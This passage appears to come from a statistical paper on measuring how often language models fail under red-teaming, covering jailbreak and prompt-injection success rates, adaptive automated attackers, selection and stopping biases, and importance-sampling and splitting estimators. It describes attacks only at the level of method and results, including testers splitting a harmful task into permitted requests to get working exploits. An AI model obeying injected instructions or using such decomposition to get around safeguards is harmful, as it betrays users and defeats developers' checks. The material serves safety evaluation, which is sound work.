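Developers publish several of these quantities. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, which is an average over the prompts tried. For attackers that adapt over several turns, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the share of cases in which the model withstands all $n$ attempts, which is one minus the success probability of an attack with a budget of $n$ attempts. OpenAI also warns that error rates on its benchmark of difficult conversations don't represent average traffic.

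Anthropic gives two success rates for one experiment on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads during a task, such as an email. Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, attacked each of 40 coding scenarios 200 times. Against Fable 5.1, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, but 31 of the 40 scenarios (78%) had at least one success.

The success probability of an attack also depends on the attacker. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version of Shade, and the order of these two models reversed:

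| Model | Successful attempts, earlier attacker | Successful attempts, stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |

Neither column shows which model is safer against attackers in general. Gray Swan trained both attackers on the same 40 scenarios it used for the test. Real attackers usually can't do this, and Anthropic calls the stronger version a stress test.

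A fully specified attack still has a success probability, which an evaluator can estimate without bias by repeating the whole attack independently, with the same budget and no memory of earlier runs. But each complete attack counts as one draw, even if it contains hundreds of requests. Anthropic ran its 400-call attacker eight times per model. If such an attacker fails at a task in all eight runs, the 95% upper bound on its success probability is $1 - 0.05^{1/8}$, or about 31%.

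### Trying again

If one prompt fails with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one failure in $k$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

For $p = 0.01$ and $k = 100$, this is 63%. It is higher than the 1% failure rate because it measures the chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts, not because the model has become less safe.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found this difference behind a published claim that one attack was better than another. The reported success rates were 89% and 31%, but the first method sampled 392 answers to each request and kept the one that looked most harmful, while the second sampled one. A prompt that draws a harmful answer 1% of the time has a 98% chance of drawing at least one in 392 tries.

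They also tested how well an attacker would do with repetition alone. They took the plain requests from another study and sent each one 50 times to Llama 2 7B at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. The most successful attack in that other study had reached 88%, although the two studies used different judges.

The formula doesn't work for an average over prompts with different failure probabilities. If half the prompts fail 2% of the time and the others never fail, the average is 1%. After 100 tries each, about 43% of the prompts will have failed at least once, but the formula gives 63%. Published figures show the same pattern. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on that 2025 model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Independent tries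 at a uniform 4.7% would have given 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred.

This also explains a puzzling result from Chouldechova and colleagues. When they raised the temperature, the single-try success rate stayed at about 20%, except at the highest settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries went up. At higher temperatures, more requests had a small chance of success instead of practically none, and a small chance on each try adds up over 49 tries.

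### Prompts with unknown probabilities

Importance sampling could correct for the team's choice of prompts if the proposal $q$ covered every failing prompt and the team knew its probabilities:

$$P = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim q}\left[\frac{D(c)}{q(c)}\,Q(c)\right].$$

But nobody knows the probability that a human tester would write a particular prompt after reading three refusals. For real traffic, $D(c)$ is usually unknown as well.

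Testing more prompts doesn't fix this, because even if the team kept drawing from the same $q$, the unweighted average would settle at $\sum_c q(c)\,Q(c)$, the failure rate on the kind of prompts this team writes. A 5% success rate over 10,000 attacks is compatible with a failure probability in ordinary use of $10^{-3}$ or $10^{-9}$. In an adaptive search, $q$ also changes after every answer, so the average may not settle at all.

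Sorting prompts into topics and weighting each topic by its share of real traffic does not fix this, because it corrects the mix of topics but not the choice of prompts within each topic. Suppose 1% of real requests concern medicines, and the model fails on 30% of the team's prompts about medicines. The estimated contribution to the overall failure probability is then 0.3%. But the team wrote its prompts to cause trouble. If the model fails on one in 100,000 ordinary questions about medicines, the true contribution is $10^{-7}$, which is 30,000 times smaller.

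A success rate of zero can't be read as a failure probability either. 10a Labs, another company that tested Fable 5.1, sent over 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing it considered usable as a weapon. If those prompts were independent draws from a fixed distribution, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of about 0.045% on the failure probability. The rule doesn't apply here because testers chose the prompts, and Anthropic doesn't use it.

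Eshra and colleagues write that automated red-teaming "forfeits the probabilistic interpretation" in exchange for finding extreme failures. A known prompt that makes up a share $D(c)$ of the traffic still gives a weak lower bound on $P$, namely $D(c)\,Q(c)$, but this bound is practically zero for a long prompt that no ordinary user would write.

### The highest rate and the first success

Even if the team only wants to know how often the model fails on one prompt, the way it selects the prompt or decides when to stop testing can bias the estimate.

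Suppose ten prompts each fail with probability 0.01, and the team tries each one 100 times. The number of failures for one prompt has a binomial distribution. If $F(j)$ is the probability of at most $j$ failures, the highest of the ten counts has the average

$$\sum_{j=0}^{99} \left(1 - F(j)^{10}\right) \approx 2.7.$$

The highest observed rate therefore averages about 0.027, nearly three times the true rate of 0.01 that every prompt shares. If the team reports this figure for its "most effective prompt", a colleague who retests it will get 0.01 on average. The bias grows with the number of prompts tested, and with 1,000 such prompts the highest observed rate averages about 0.055.

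Now suppose a team tries one prompt until it fails, on try number $T$, and reports a rate of $1/T$. The average report is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\right] = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{t}\,p(1-p)^{t-1} = \frac{-p \log p}{1-p}.$$

At $p = 0.001$ this is about 0.0069, which is 6.9 times too high. Much of the excess comes from lucky runs. About one run in a hundred stops within ten tries and gives an estimate of at least 0.1. The median estimate is about 0.0014, which is also too high. The relative bias grows as failures get rarer, reaching a factor of about 13.8 at $p = 10^{-6}$.

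The team can remove this bias by continuing until the $r$-th failure, with $r$ at least 2, and reporting

$$\hat{p} = \frac{r-1}{T-1}.$$

This works because counting the first try as 1 if it fails and 0 otherwise already gives an unbiased, though very crude, estimate of $p$. The last try must be a failure, and given $T$, the other $r-1$ failures are equally likely to be anywhere among the first $T-1$ tries, so the chance that the first try failed is $(r-1)/(T-1)$. Replacing the crude estimate with this conditional average leaves its overall average at $p$. Subtracting 1 from both counts also removes the bias at a single splitting level when the algorithm keeps simulating until a set number of particles survive.

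The team can also set a maximum of $n$ tries. If it has seen only $x < r$ failures after $n$ tries, it should report $x/n$, and the argument about the first try still works. With no maximum and small $p$, the relative error is about $1/\sqrt{r-2}$ when $r$ is above 2, so an error of 10% takes about 102 failures. The formula applies only if every try uses the same prompt and model. If the team rewords the prompt after each refusal, there is no single $p$ to estimate.

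### Averages that come out too low

When a team compares several prompts, it will naturally spend more tries on those that seem to work. This usually makes the observed success rates too low rather than too high. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that each option's sample mean is then too low on average, or at best unbiased.

Their theorem, applied to prompts, has two conditions. First, a prompt that would get the next try with a low observed rate would also get it with a higher one, all else being equal. Second, when a prompt doesn't get the next try, its results must not affect which other prompt does. The second condition isn't needed when there are only two prompts. The bias is zero only if the number of tries a prompt gets doesn't depend on its own results.

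The smallest example has two prompts, with failure probabilities $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. The team tries each once and gives a third try to the one with the higher observed rate, or to the first prompt if they tie. The biases are

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu_1(1-\mu_1)\,\mu_2 \quad \text{and} \quad -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu_2(1-\mu_2)(1-\mu_1).$$

The first prompt gets a second try unless it passes and the second prompt fails. In that case its observed rate stays at 0, whereas another try would have raised it to $\mu_1/2$ on average. The second prompt gets another try only if it fails and the first passes, so the extra try can lower its observed rate but never raise it. If both failure probabilities are 0.01, the second prompt's observed rate averages about 0.0051, roughly half the true value.

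A red team generally tries a prompt more often after early successes, and the extra tries pull the average success rate back towards the true probability. After early failures it tries the prompt less, so the average stays low. A team that instead stops at the first success keeps the high averages from early successes and continues testing after failures, so its estimate $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of tries, is too high on average.

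In the same experiment, the reported rate can be too low or too high on average, depending on how the prompt is chosen. If both prompts in the example have a failure probability of 0.5, the observed rate for a prompt chosen in advance averages 0.44, while the higher of the two observed rates averages 0.69.

More data doesn't always remove the downward bias. In simulations by Nie and colleagues, a greedy search, which always picks the option with the highest average so far, could stop testing the best option after poor early results. The bias in that option's estimated average then levelled off instead of disappearing. An algorithm that kept returning to less-tested options brought this bias close to zero. A separate sample, drawn without regard to the earlier results, avoids the bias.

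### When the judge or the model changes

So far the definition of failure and the model have stayed the same. In practice, both often change during months of testing.

Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of a fixed set of attacks, and the judge catches every failure but also flags 1% of harmless answers. The observed failure rate is about 1.1%. Before the next round, the evaluator switches to a judge that still catches every failure but flags only 0.1% of harmless answers. The observed rate drops to about 0.2%, and the model appears more than five times safer, though it hasn't changed. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets evolve, so readers generally shouldn't compare its latest scores with those in earlier system cards.

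Even when one judge is used throughout, success rates can mislead if the judge makes different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the expected success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens, for instance, if the judge catches 76% of failures and flags 16% of harmless answers for one model, but 90% and 30% for the other. They also cite a study in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models. Attacks can also change a judge's error rates. For example, strings of nonsense may make a model ramble in ways that a judge mistakes for compliance.

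Even people can disagree on the number of successes if they haven't agreed on what counts as one. Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks of Fable 5.1. Anthropic found that one was work its policy permits, and that in the other ten the testers had split a task into requests that the policy also permits. Four of those ten sessions ended with a working exploit, each with help from a second, weaker model. The number of successes could therefore be 11 if every candidate break counts, 4 if only working exploits count, or 0 if permitted requests don't count.

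The model behind an interface can change as well. When a safety classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1 as possible hacking, the system may pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the coding test with the earlier attacker, the older model produced 95% of the valid responses, and attacks on it succeeded 9.77% of the time. None of the attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. The published 9.26% success rate fairly describes the combined system in that test, but it mostly measures the older model. Fable 5.1's results on those 369 requests also don't show how it would handle the others, because the classifier determined which requests reached it.

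Changes like this make it hard to follow one model over time. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Shade succeeded against Opus 5, in its thinking mode, in 0.56% of coding attempts and 13 of 40 scenarios. In September, after Anthropic had started to include answers from the fallback model, the figures for the same model and mode were 2.68% and 27 of 40. On a separate prompt-injection benchmark, the attack success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%, after Gray Swan had also added scenarios and attacks.

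Pooling rounds of red-teaming can produce a success rate that matches no version of the model. If 50 of 1,000 attacks succeed, the developer fixes the weakness, and 2 of the next 1,000 succeed, the pooled rate is 2.6%, although the rate was 5% for the old version and 0.2% for the new one.

### Searching without estimating

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing success rates makes sense only if the underlying quantities are comparable and the tests measure them validly. They ask evaluators to define success, the distribution of harmful requests, and the conditions under which the attacker works. The requests also need checking. They examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from one published set. Complying with only one of them would clearly have violated the policy that the prompts were meant to test, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

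They also accept the reply that much red-teaming was never meant to measure anything. A single harmful answer is an "existence proof" and can reveal a kind of failure nobody had thought to look for. The biases above don't affect that use, because the model gave the answer, however the team found it.

In *BLOOM-WILT*, Skapars and Manino (2026) go further and argue that probability estimates are less useful than plausible examples, which developers can study to find the cause of a failure or use to train the model or its monitors. Their program extends BLOOM, an automated auditor that takes a description of a behaviour, invents scenarios and simulates the user. A judge then scores each conversation from 0 to 10. The extension, WILT, revises the simulated user's strategy based on earlier scores and steers the model's choice of tokens towards the behaviour. Scores were higher with WILT than with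 BLOOM alone in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour.

Its main result is easy to misread as a frequency. WILT raised the "mean behaviour presence" for encouragement of self-harm by Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, from 51% to 100%. Presence is the judge's average score written as a percentage, so 51% could mean that half the conversations showed the behaviour fully or that all of them showed it moderately. The 51% also comes from keeping only the highest-scoring of several conversations for each scenario. With one conversation per scenario, plain BLOOM scored 23.5%.

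To show that the model's answers are realistic, the paper also reports their geometric mean probability per token, which is not the probability of the behaviour. For plain BLOOM's best conversations, it was 27.5%. At that rate, a particular 100-token answer has a probability of about $10^{-56}$, but so do countless other ordinary answers. The measure shows that WILT's answers are about as typical, token by token, as those the model gives without steering, but not how often one of them would be harmful.

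WILT could in principle compute importance weights for its steered answers, since the model's token probabilities are available both with and without steering. But it excludes very improbable tokens, which could hide some failures, and then selects the best conversations. Its simulated users also aren't a sample of real users. None of this matters much for finding examples of failures, which was Skapars and Manino's goal.

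Examples alone are less useful for judging whether a fix has worked. If a developer trains a model on the failures a search has found, and the same search then finds nothing, the behaviour may have become rarer in ordinary use, or it may be just as common but harder for that search to find. To tell the difference, the developer needs estimates of how often the behaviour occurs before and after the fix, under the same reference distribution and with the same judge.

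## Which adaptive choices leave the estimate unbiased?

Red-teamers can learn from earlier results without biasing an estimate, provided they make each choice before the random draws it affects. For example, a team might work in rounds. At the start of each round, it picks a design, such as a score function, a set of levels or a distribution of prompts. Then it makes new random draws and computes an estimate. The design can depend in any way on what the team has observed so far.

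### Decide first, then draw

Let $\hat{p}_t$ be the estimate from round $t$, and $H_{t-1}$ the history before that round. The lemma needs one condition, which is that the new draws give the right answer on average whatever happened earlier:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{p}_t \mid H_{t-1}] = p \quad \text{for every possible history.}$$

If this holds in all $T$ rounds, and the team fixes weights $a_1, \ldots, a_T$ in advance that add up to 1, the weighted average is unbiased. To prove it, average the condition over all histories, which gives $\mathbb{E}[\hat{p}_t] = p$ for each round. Then

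$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t\,\hat{p}_t\right] = \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t\,\mathbb{E}[\hat{p}_t] = p \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t = p.$$

The rounds don't have to be independent, but they are uncorrelated. For an earlier round $s$, the error $\hat{p}_s - p$ is already part of the history when round $t$ begins, so

$$\mathbb{E}[(\hat{p}_s - p)(\hat{p}_t - p)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{p}_s - p)\,\mathbb{E}[\hat{p}_t - p \mid H_{t-1}]\big] = 0.$$

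The variance of the average is therefore $\sum_t a_t^2 \operatorname{Var}(\hat{p}_t)$, as it would be for independent rounds. With equal weights, the usual estimate of this variance, $s^2/T$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the $\hat{p}_t$ across rounds, is also unbiased.

The weight $a_t$ can depend on $H_{t-1}$, the history before round $t$, as long as the weights always add up to 1. Because $a_t$ is fixed before the team makes its draws in round $t$, $\mathbb{E}[a_t\,\hat{p}_t \mid H_{t-1}] = a_t\,p$.

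The model, the judge, the decoding rule and the reference distribution must stay the same, or $p$ changes between rounds. The team must also fix the number of rounds in advance and count every round, including those that give an estimate of zero. Otherwise the estimate has the selection and stopping biases described earlier.

### Weights that depend on the results

*Adaptive Importance Sampling for Estimation in Structured Domains* (2013) warns that giving more weight to the rounds that look most precise can bias the average. If a round's weight is based on its own sample variance, the weight and the estimate depend on the same draws.

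For example, suppose the failure probability is 2%, and two equally large rounds of direct sampling find failure rates of 1% and 3%. Their plain average is 2%. The sample variance is proportional to $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$, so weighting by its inverse gives the lower estimate about 2.9 times the weight of the higher one, and the result is 1.5%. As long as both estimates are below one half, the lower one always gets more weight, so the weighted estimate is too low on average. A round with no failures has a sample variance of zero and would get all the weight.

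Later rounds are often better than early ones because the team has learned from them, so equal weights can be wasteful. Owen and Zhou (2019), in *The square root rule for adaptive importance sampling*, recommend giving round $k$ a weight proportional to $\sqrt{k}$. With ten rounds, the first gets 4.5% of the weight and the last gets 14.1%. These weights don't depend on the results, so the weighted average stays unbiased. If the variance of round $k$ is proportional to $k^{-y}$ for some unknown $y$ between 0 and 1, the variance of the weighted average is at most 9/8 of the lowest possible.

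### Choosing the next splitting run

By the lemma, a red team can redesign the splitting algorithm between runs without biasing the estimate. In the earlier example, a model gives dangerous instructions mostly inside innocent-looking stories, which a poor score discards. If a red-teamer finds one of these stories by hand, the team can write a new score that keeps unfinished stories. Given the history, the new score is a fixed function, so the next run's estimate is unbiased for the same reference distribution, and it is far more likely to be close to the true value.

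The next run must start from newly drawn particles. The team can't add the story it found to these particles, because it didn't draw that story from the reference distribution. Setting levels during a run also leaves the estimate unbiased if the martingale theorem for token-by-token generation applies. With Markov chain moves on whole prompts, setting levels this way gives the estimate a small bias that averaging over runs doesn't remove.

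Choosing the second run's budget after seeing the first run's result can bias the combined estimate, even if each run is unbiased. Suppose the first run returns 0 or $2p$ with equal probability. The team makes the second run three times as large as the first after a zero, and the same size otherwise. If it weights the runs by their numbers of particles, the expected average is $\tfrac{3}{4}p$ after a zero and $\tfrac{1}{2}(2p) + \tfrac{1}{2}p = \tfrac{3}{2}p$ after $2p$. The overall expectation is $1.125p$, which is 12.5% too high. The bias arises because the first run's result determines the size of the second run, and therefore the first run's own weight.

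Equal weights would avoid this bias. Fixing the total number of particles in advance and always using all of them would also avoid it, because each run's share of the total is then known before the run starts.

### Choosing the prompt

When the team chooses a prompt $c_t$ and estimates how often the model fails on it, new draws give

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{Q}_t \mid H_{t-1}] = Q(c_t).$$

Each estimate is unbiased for the prompt the team chose. But the right-hand side changes with the prompt, so the lemma doesn't apply to an average over several prompts. The calculation also doesn't involve the reference distribution.

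Very similar prompts can have very different failure probabilities. Angell and colleagues had the language model Grok-3 rewrite 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to get around safety training. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated failure probability was $9.3 \times 10^{-7}$, but 0.19 for the worst rewrite. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates such gaps, but direct sampling confirmed that the rewrites with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner.

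We can use estimates for single prompts to learn about a distribution if the prompts are drawn from it at random. If a prompt exceeds a failure rate $\tau$ with probability $r$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds it is $1 - (1-r)^n$. Angell and colleagues randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 rewrites to an evaluation set and used their estimated failure probabilities to predict the highest ones among the rest. The predictions were accurate, but rewrites of the same request seem, from the description, to have ended up in both sets, which would have made the task easier than predicting entirely new requests.

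### An attacker with known probabilities

An automated attacker may be a language model that writes prompts. Its probability of writing a particular prompt is the product of its token probabilities, so importance weights can correct for its choices. Let $q_t(c)$ be the probability that it writes prompt $c$ in round $t$, given the history. The team draws a prompt from $q_t$, gets one answer from the target model and records

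$$\hat{p}_t = \frac{D(c)}{q_t(c)}\,h(x, c),$$

where $h$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Given the history, the average is

$$\sum_{c:\,q_t(c) > 0} q_t(c)\,\frac{D(c)}{q_t(c)}\,Q(c) = \sum_{c:\,q_t(c) > 0} D(c)\,Q(c).$$

This equals the failure probability $P$ if the attacker can write every prompt that can make the target fail and has a positive probability under $D$, which is called the coverage condition. In adaptive importance sampling, the attacker changes its strategy after each answer, and the lemma still applies if the coverage condition holds in every round.

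The probabilities must match how the attacker actually chooses its prompts. If it writes ten candidates and sends the most promising one, that candidate's token probabilities don't give the probability that the attacker sends it. Decoding rules that exclude unlikely tokens can violate the coverage condition. An attacker that reasons before writing is easier to handle, because the team can treat the finished reasoning as part of the history and use the probability of the prompt given that reasoning. The attacker must then be able to write every failing prompt after any reasoning, and the weights may vary enormously.

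Wu and Hilton used a method of this kind, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling. It draws a first batch of prompts from the reference distribution and computes gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position would raise the target token's score. It then makes the tokens with higher estimates more likely in the next batch, and repeats this for 256 batches of 256 prompts. Each batch's importance estimate uses the distribution that batch was drawn from, and the final estimate is the plain average of these. The average is exactly unbiased because a batch's gradients affect only later batches and no allowed token gets probability zero.

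The second method, Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling, changes one token at a time and can find tokens that work only in combination. It isn't exactly unbiased, because its Markov chain only gradually approaches the intended distribution and the method estimates a normalising constant from the same samples.

Wu and Hilton's loss function can't handle the zeros that both methods often return, so they first fitted a curve that turned each estimate $x$ into $ax^c + b$. The average losses, where lower is better, were:

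| Layers in the model | Best constant guess | Quadratic logit decomposition | Token gradients | Metropolis–Hastings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.49 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 2.59 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 2.62 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Searching for prompts did better here than extrapolating from activations, but the later benchmark described above found the opposite. The treatment of zeros may explain part of the difference. The fitted curve also makes the scored estimates biased, even for the token-gradient method.

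### A failing region the attacker never visits

Let the target fail on two kinds of prompt, A and B, and on nothing else. Under the reference distribution, A has probability $6 \times 10^{-7}$ and B has $4 \times 10^{-7}$, so $P = 10^{-6}$. To keep the arithmetic simple, the attacker picks prompts within each kind in the same proportions as the reference distribution. The table compares four attackers, each with 1,000 draws:

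| Attacker | Chance that a run includes B | Average estimate | Standard deviation, relative to $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes A half the time, never B | 0 | $6 \times 10^{-7}$ | 1.9% |
| Writes A half the time, B once in 100,000 draws | 1% | $10^{-6}$ | 400% |
| The first attacker, with 10% of draws from the reference distribution | 0.004% | $10^{-6}$ | 6,300% |
| Writes A 30% of the time and B 20% | practically 100% | $10^{-6}$ | 3.2% |

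The first attacker's estimate is 40% too low on average but varies the least. The second attacker satisfies the coverage condition, but 99% of runs still give an estimate of about $6 \times 10^{-7}$. In the other 1%, a prompt of kind B appears with a weight of 0.04, and the estimate is about 40 times too high.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that the weights in a sample can't show whether the proposal has missed other kinds of failure. The usual diagnostic, effective sample size, measures how evenly the weights are spread, so the first attacker would get a perfect score for the failures it finds.

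Mixing in draws from the reference distribution guarantees coverage. If the team draws from $D$ with probability $\varepsilon$ and from the attacker otherwise, it weights every prompt by

$$\frac{D(c)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,q(c) + \varepsilon\,D(c)} \le \frac{1}{\varepsilon},$$

whichever source the prompt came from. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, no weight can exceed 10. The average squared contribution of a draw is then at most $P/\varepsilon$, so the relative error is at most $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon n P}$, about the same as for direct sampling with $\varepsilon n$ draws.

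Mixing makes the estimate unbiased, but the attacker still has to find B for a single run to be informative. In the third row, it takes 25 million draws on average to see B once. The standard deviation is about twice that of direct sampling with 1,000 draws, because 90% of the draws go to an attacker that never writes B.

Some failures are practically impossible to find by searching. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is designed to be hard to reverse, so finding an input with a given hash is computationally infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

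### Real traffic can be sampled but not computed

A chatbot's operator can draw random messages from its logs but doesn't know the probability of each message, since most long messages occur only once. A language model trained on the logs would assign every message a probability, but the weighted estimate would then apply to that model's distribution rather than to the traffic. The formula with $D(c)/q(c)$ therefore cannot be used for prompts that an attacker writes.

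The operator can instead draw real messages and use what the red team has learned to decide which ones to test. A classifier gives each message a probability $a(c)$ of being tested, and each failure counts as $1/a(c)$. If the operator draws $M$ messages, adds up these counts and divides by $M$, the average is

$$\sum_c D(c)\,a(c)\,\frac{Q(c)}{a(c)} = \sum_c D(c)\,Q(c) = P.$$

The unknown $D(c)$ never has to be computed. The coverage condition now requires $a(c)$ to be positive for every message that can cause a failure.

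For example, when $P = 10^{-5}$, an operator might draw ten million messages, then test all of the 10,000 that look riskiest and one in a thousand of the others. This takes about 20,000 calls to the target. If 99% of the failure probability comes from the risky group, the relative error is 33%, compared with 224% for direct sampling with the same number of calls. Most runs have a smaller error than 33%, but about one in a thousand tests a failing message from the other group, which counts as a thousand failures.

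Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, used this idea to test two simulated agents, a car driver and a humanoid that had to stay standing. Their classifier predicted how likely an agent was to fail from a given starting situation. The finished humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 attempts, too rarely to provide enough training data, so they trained the classifier on failures of earlier, weaker versions. For the final estimate, they kept drawing situations until a set number had been accepted for testing, and used separate draws to estimate the average acceptance probability.

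They also proved that the best acceptance probability is proportional to the square root of the failure probability. If one situation fails 100 times as often as another, it should get ten times as many tests per occurrence.

The results show how much harder estimation is than search:

| Agent | Reduction in attempts to find one failure | Attempts needed for an estimate within a factor of 3 in 95% of runs | Same, with direct sampling |
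|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 198-fold | 750 | 11,000 |
| Humanoid | 3,100-fold | 15,000 | 510,000 |

For the humanoid, the gain was 3,100-fold for finding a failure but only 34-fold for estimating the probability, because an estimator has to cover all situations while a search can target the most dangerous one. Uesato and colleagues also tried replaying situations that had caused failures during training. This found no failures in one humanoid agent because it had learned to handle those situations, though it still failed in others. A red team that relies on a fixed collection of old jailbreaks could similarly miss the failures that remain.

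One of their practical suggestions would bias the result. They propose running direct sampling alongside their estimator and using the direct estimate if direct sampling finds "at least several failures". This keeps the direct estimate when it is high and replaces it when it is low. If direct sampling produces three failures on average and the rule requires at least three, the combined estimate is about 22% too high on average. Averaging the two estimates with fixed weights would avoid this.

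### Learned proposals for answers

The same lemma covers a proposal for the model's answers, provided that the developer trains it first, freezes it and then draws new samples from it. Angell and colleagues make their unsafe proposal by steering the model, and they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. They compute the average difference between the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, and add it to the activations while the model generates an answer. They use 10% of the requests to choose the steering strength and two other settings.

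One of the other settings mixes the unsafe model with the target at every token, which guarantees coverage but bounds the weights only weakly. If the target has a share of 0.1 in the mixture, each token's ratio is at most 10, so the weight of a 100-token answer can in principle reach $10^{100}$. Choosing one of the two models at random for the whole answer, with the same probabilities, would limit the weight to 10. The third setting samples from the target after a certain number of tokens, so later tokens leave the weight unchanged.

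Iterative unalignment, the method of Yang and colleagues, trains a copy of the model to fail more often. It needs no examples of failure, but it needs a surrogate, which is a quantity that training can increase and that rises as failure becomes more likely. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original, which stops the copy from concentrating on a few easy ways to fail. After 300 training steps, the developer freezes the copy and draws new answers from it.

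The main tests measured how often a particular token appears in an answer. Next-token probabilities give accurate reference values for such events, even when the probability is near $10^{-9}$. For ten-token answers from GPT-2 Small and probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$, the method needed about 349 answers to get within a factor of ten in 95% of runs, while direct sampling needed about 87 million. Even with training included, the method cut computing time more than 800-fold at every answer length tested. For common events, training takes more computing than it saves. The method took about 146 times as much computing as direct sampling for the event that "the", "was" and "and" all appear, which has a probability of 0.0066.

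These tests favour the method because the surrogate was the probability of the token that defined the event. A harmful plan has no such obvious surrogate. If the surrogate doesn't capture some kinds of failure, the penalty can't recover them, and most estimates will be too low even though the estimator is formally unbiased.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* instead uses Markov chains that favour stories with extreme scores. Each move cuts a story at a random point, has the model write a new ending and accepts or rejects the result. The researchers ran chains at ten strengths of preference for high scores and ten for low scores, added 200,000 ordinary stories, and reweighted the combined sample to recover the original distribution. The estimates are consistent but not exactly unbiased. When the researchers doubled the length of the chains, some estimates in the tails changed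 by nearly 100%. They conclude that those estimates probably have the right order of magnitude.

Yang and colleagues compared the two methods on five tokens, giving the Markov chains 38% more computing time:

| Reference probability | Iterative unalignment | Markov chains |
|---|---|---|
| $6.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $6.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $6.0 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ | $7.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | $7.4 \times 10^{-6}$ |
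| $1.8 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0 |
| $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ | $9.4 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0 |
| $1.4 \times 10^{-8}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0 |

They didn't tune the chains for each token, so a better-adjusted version might reach rarer events.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Another approach uses less compute by measuring failures where they are common and extending the trend. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, blend a safety-trained model, Qwen 3 4B, with a version whose tendency to refuse has been removed. At each token they mix the two models' logits, the raw scores that determine the token probabilities, using a weight $\alpha$ that runs from 0 (the unsafe model) to 1 (the original). They measure how often the mixture complies with a harmful request at several values of $\alpha$, fit a straight line to the logarithm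 of that rate and read off the value at $\alpha = 1$.

This estimate is not guaranteed to be unbiased, because the line may not stay straight. If the model complies 10% of the time at $\alpha = 0.6$ and 1% at $\alpha = 0.8$, the line predicts 0.1% at $\alpha = 1$. If refusals become much stronger near $\alpha = 1$ and the true rate there is 0.001%, the prediction is 100 times too high. Sampling more answers at 0.6 and 0.8 would make the prediction more precise but would not correct this error. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is an empirical pattern that may not hold elsewhere.

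The 30-fold saving also comes from a test of ranking prompts, which is easier than estimating a probability. The test used prompts with which the model never complied in 100 tries, and measured how well each method could identify those that would succeed at least once in 100,000 tries. A method whose estimates were all ten times too high would get the same score as one whose estimates were correct. Extrapolation is therefore promising for choosing which prompts to study, but its estimates of the failure probability need to be checked with an unbiased method.

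### Attacker and target as one process

We may also want to estimate the probability that an adaptive red-teaming attack succeeds. If a program attacks a chatbot over several turns, using each answer to write its next message, the attacker and the target together form one random process. If the state includes the whole conversation and everything either program has stored, the process is a Markov chain, and splitting applies to it just as it does to a single answer. Each particle is a conversation. The algorithm copies the promising ones and lets both programs continue each copy with new randomness.

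The estimate is unbiased for the probability that this attacker succeeds against this target within its budget. The attacker can adapt freely within a conversation because its reactions are part of the process being sampled. For example, an attack might get the target to play a fictional chemist in 2% of conversations, and then obtain dangerous instructions in 0.5% of those, for a success probability of $10^{-4}$. Splitting with 1,000 conversations at each stage would have a relative error of about 50% if the copies were independent, compared with about 224% for direct sampling with 2,000 conversations.

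The algorithm must be able to restore everything that affects the conversation to an earlier state, including the attacker's private notes and any files or websites that the programs have changed. Conversations in the same run must not share lessons, because an attacker that learns from other conversations is a different process. If developers retrain the attacker between runs, each run gives an unbiased estimate of a different attacker's success probability. Human red-teamers can't take part in this form of splitting because they can't continue repeatedly from the same point without remembering their other attempts.

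Importance sampling works for conversations too. Angell and colleagues propose, but don't test, replacing the target with an unsafe version while a simulated user responds. The user's probabilities are the same with either version, so they cancel, and the weight of a conversation with $n$ turns is

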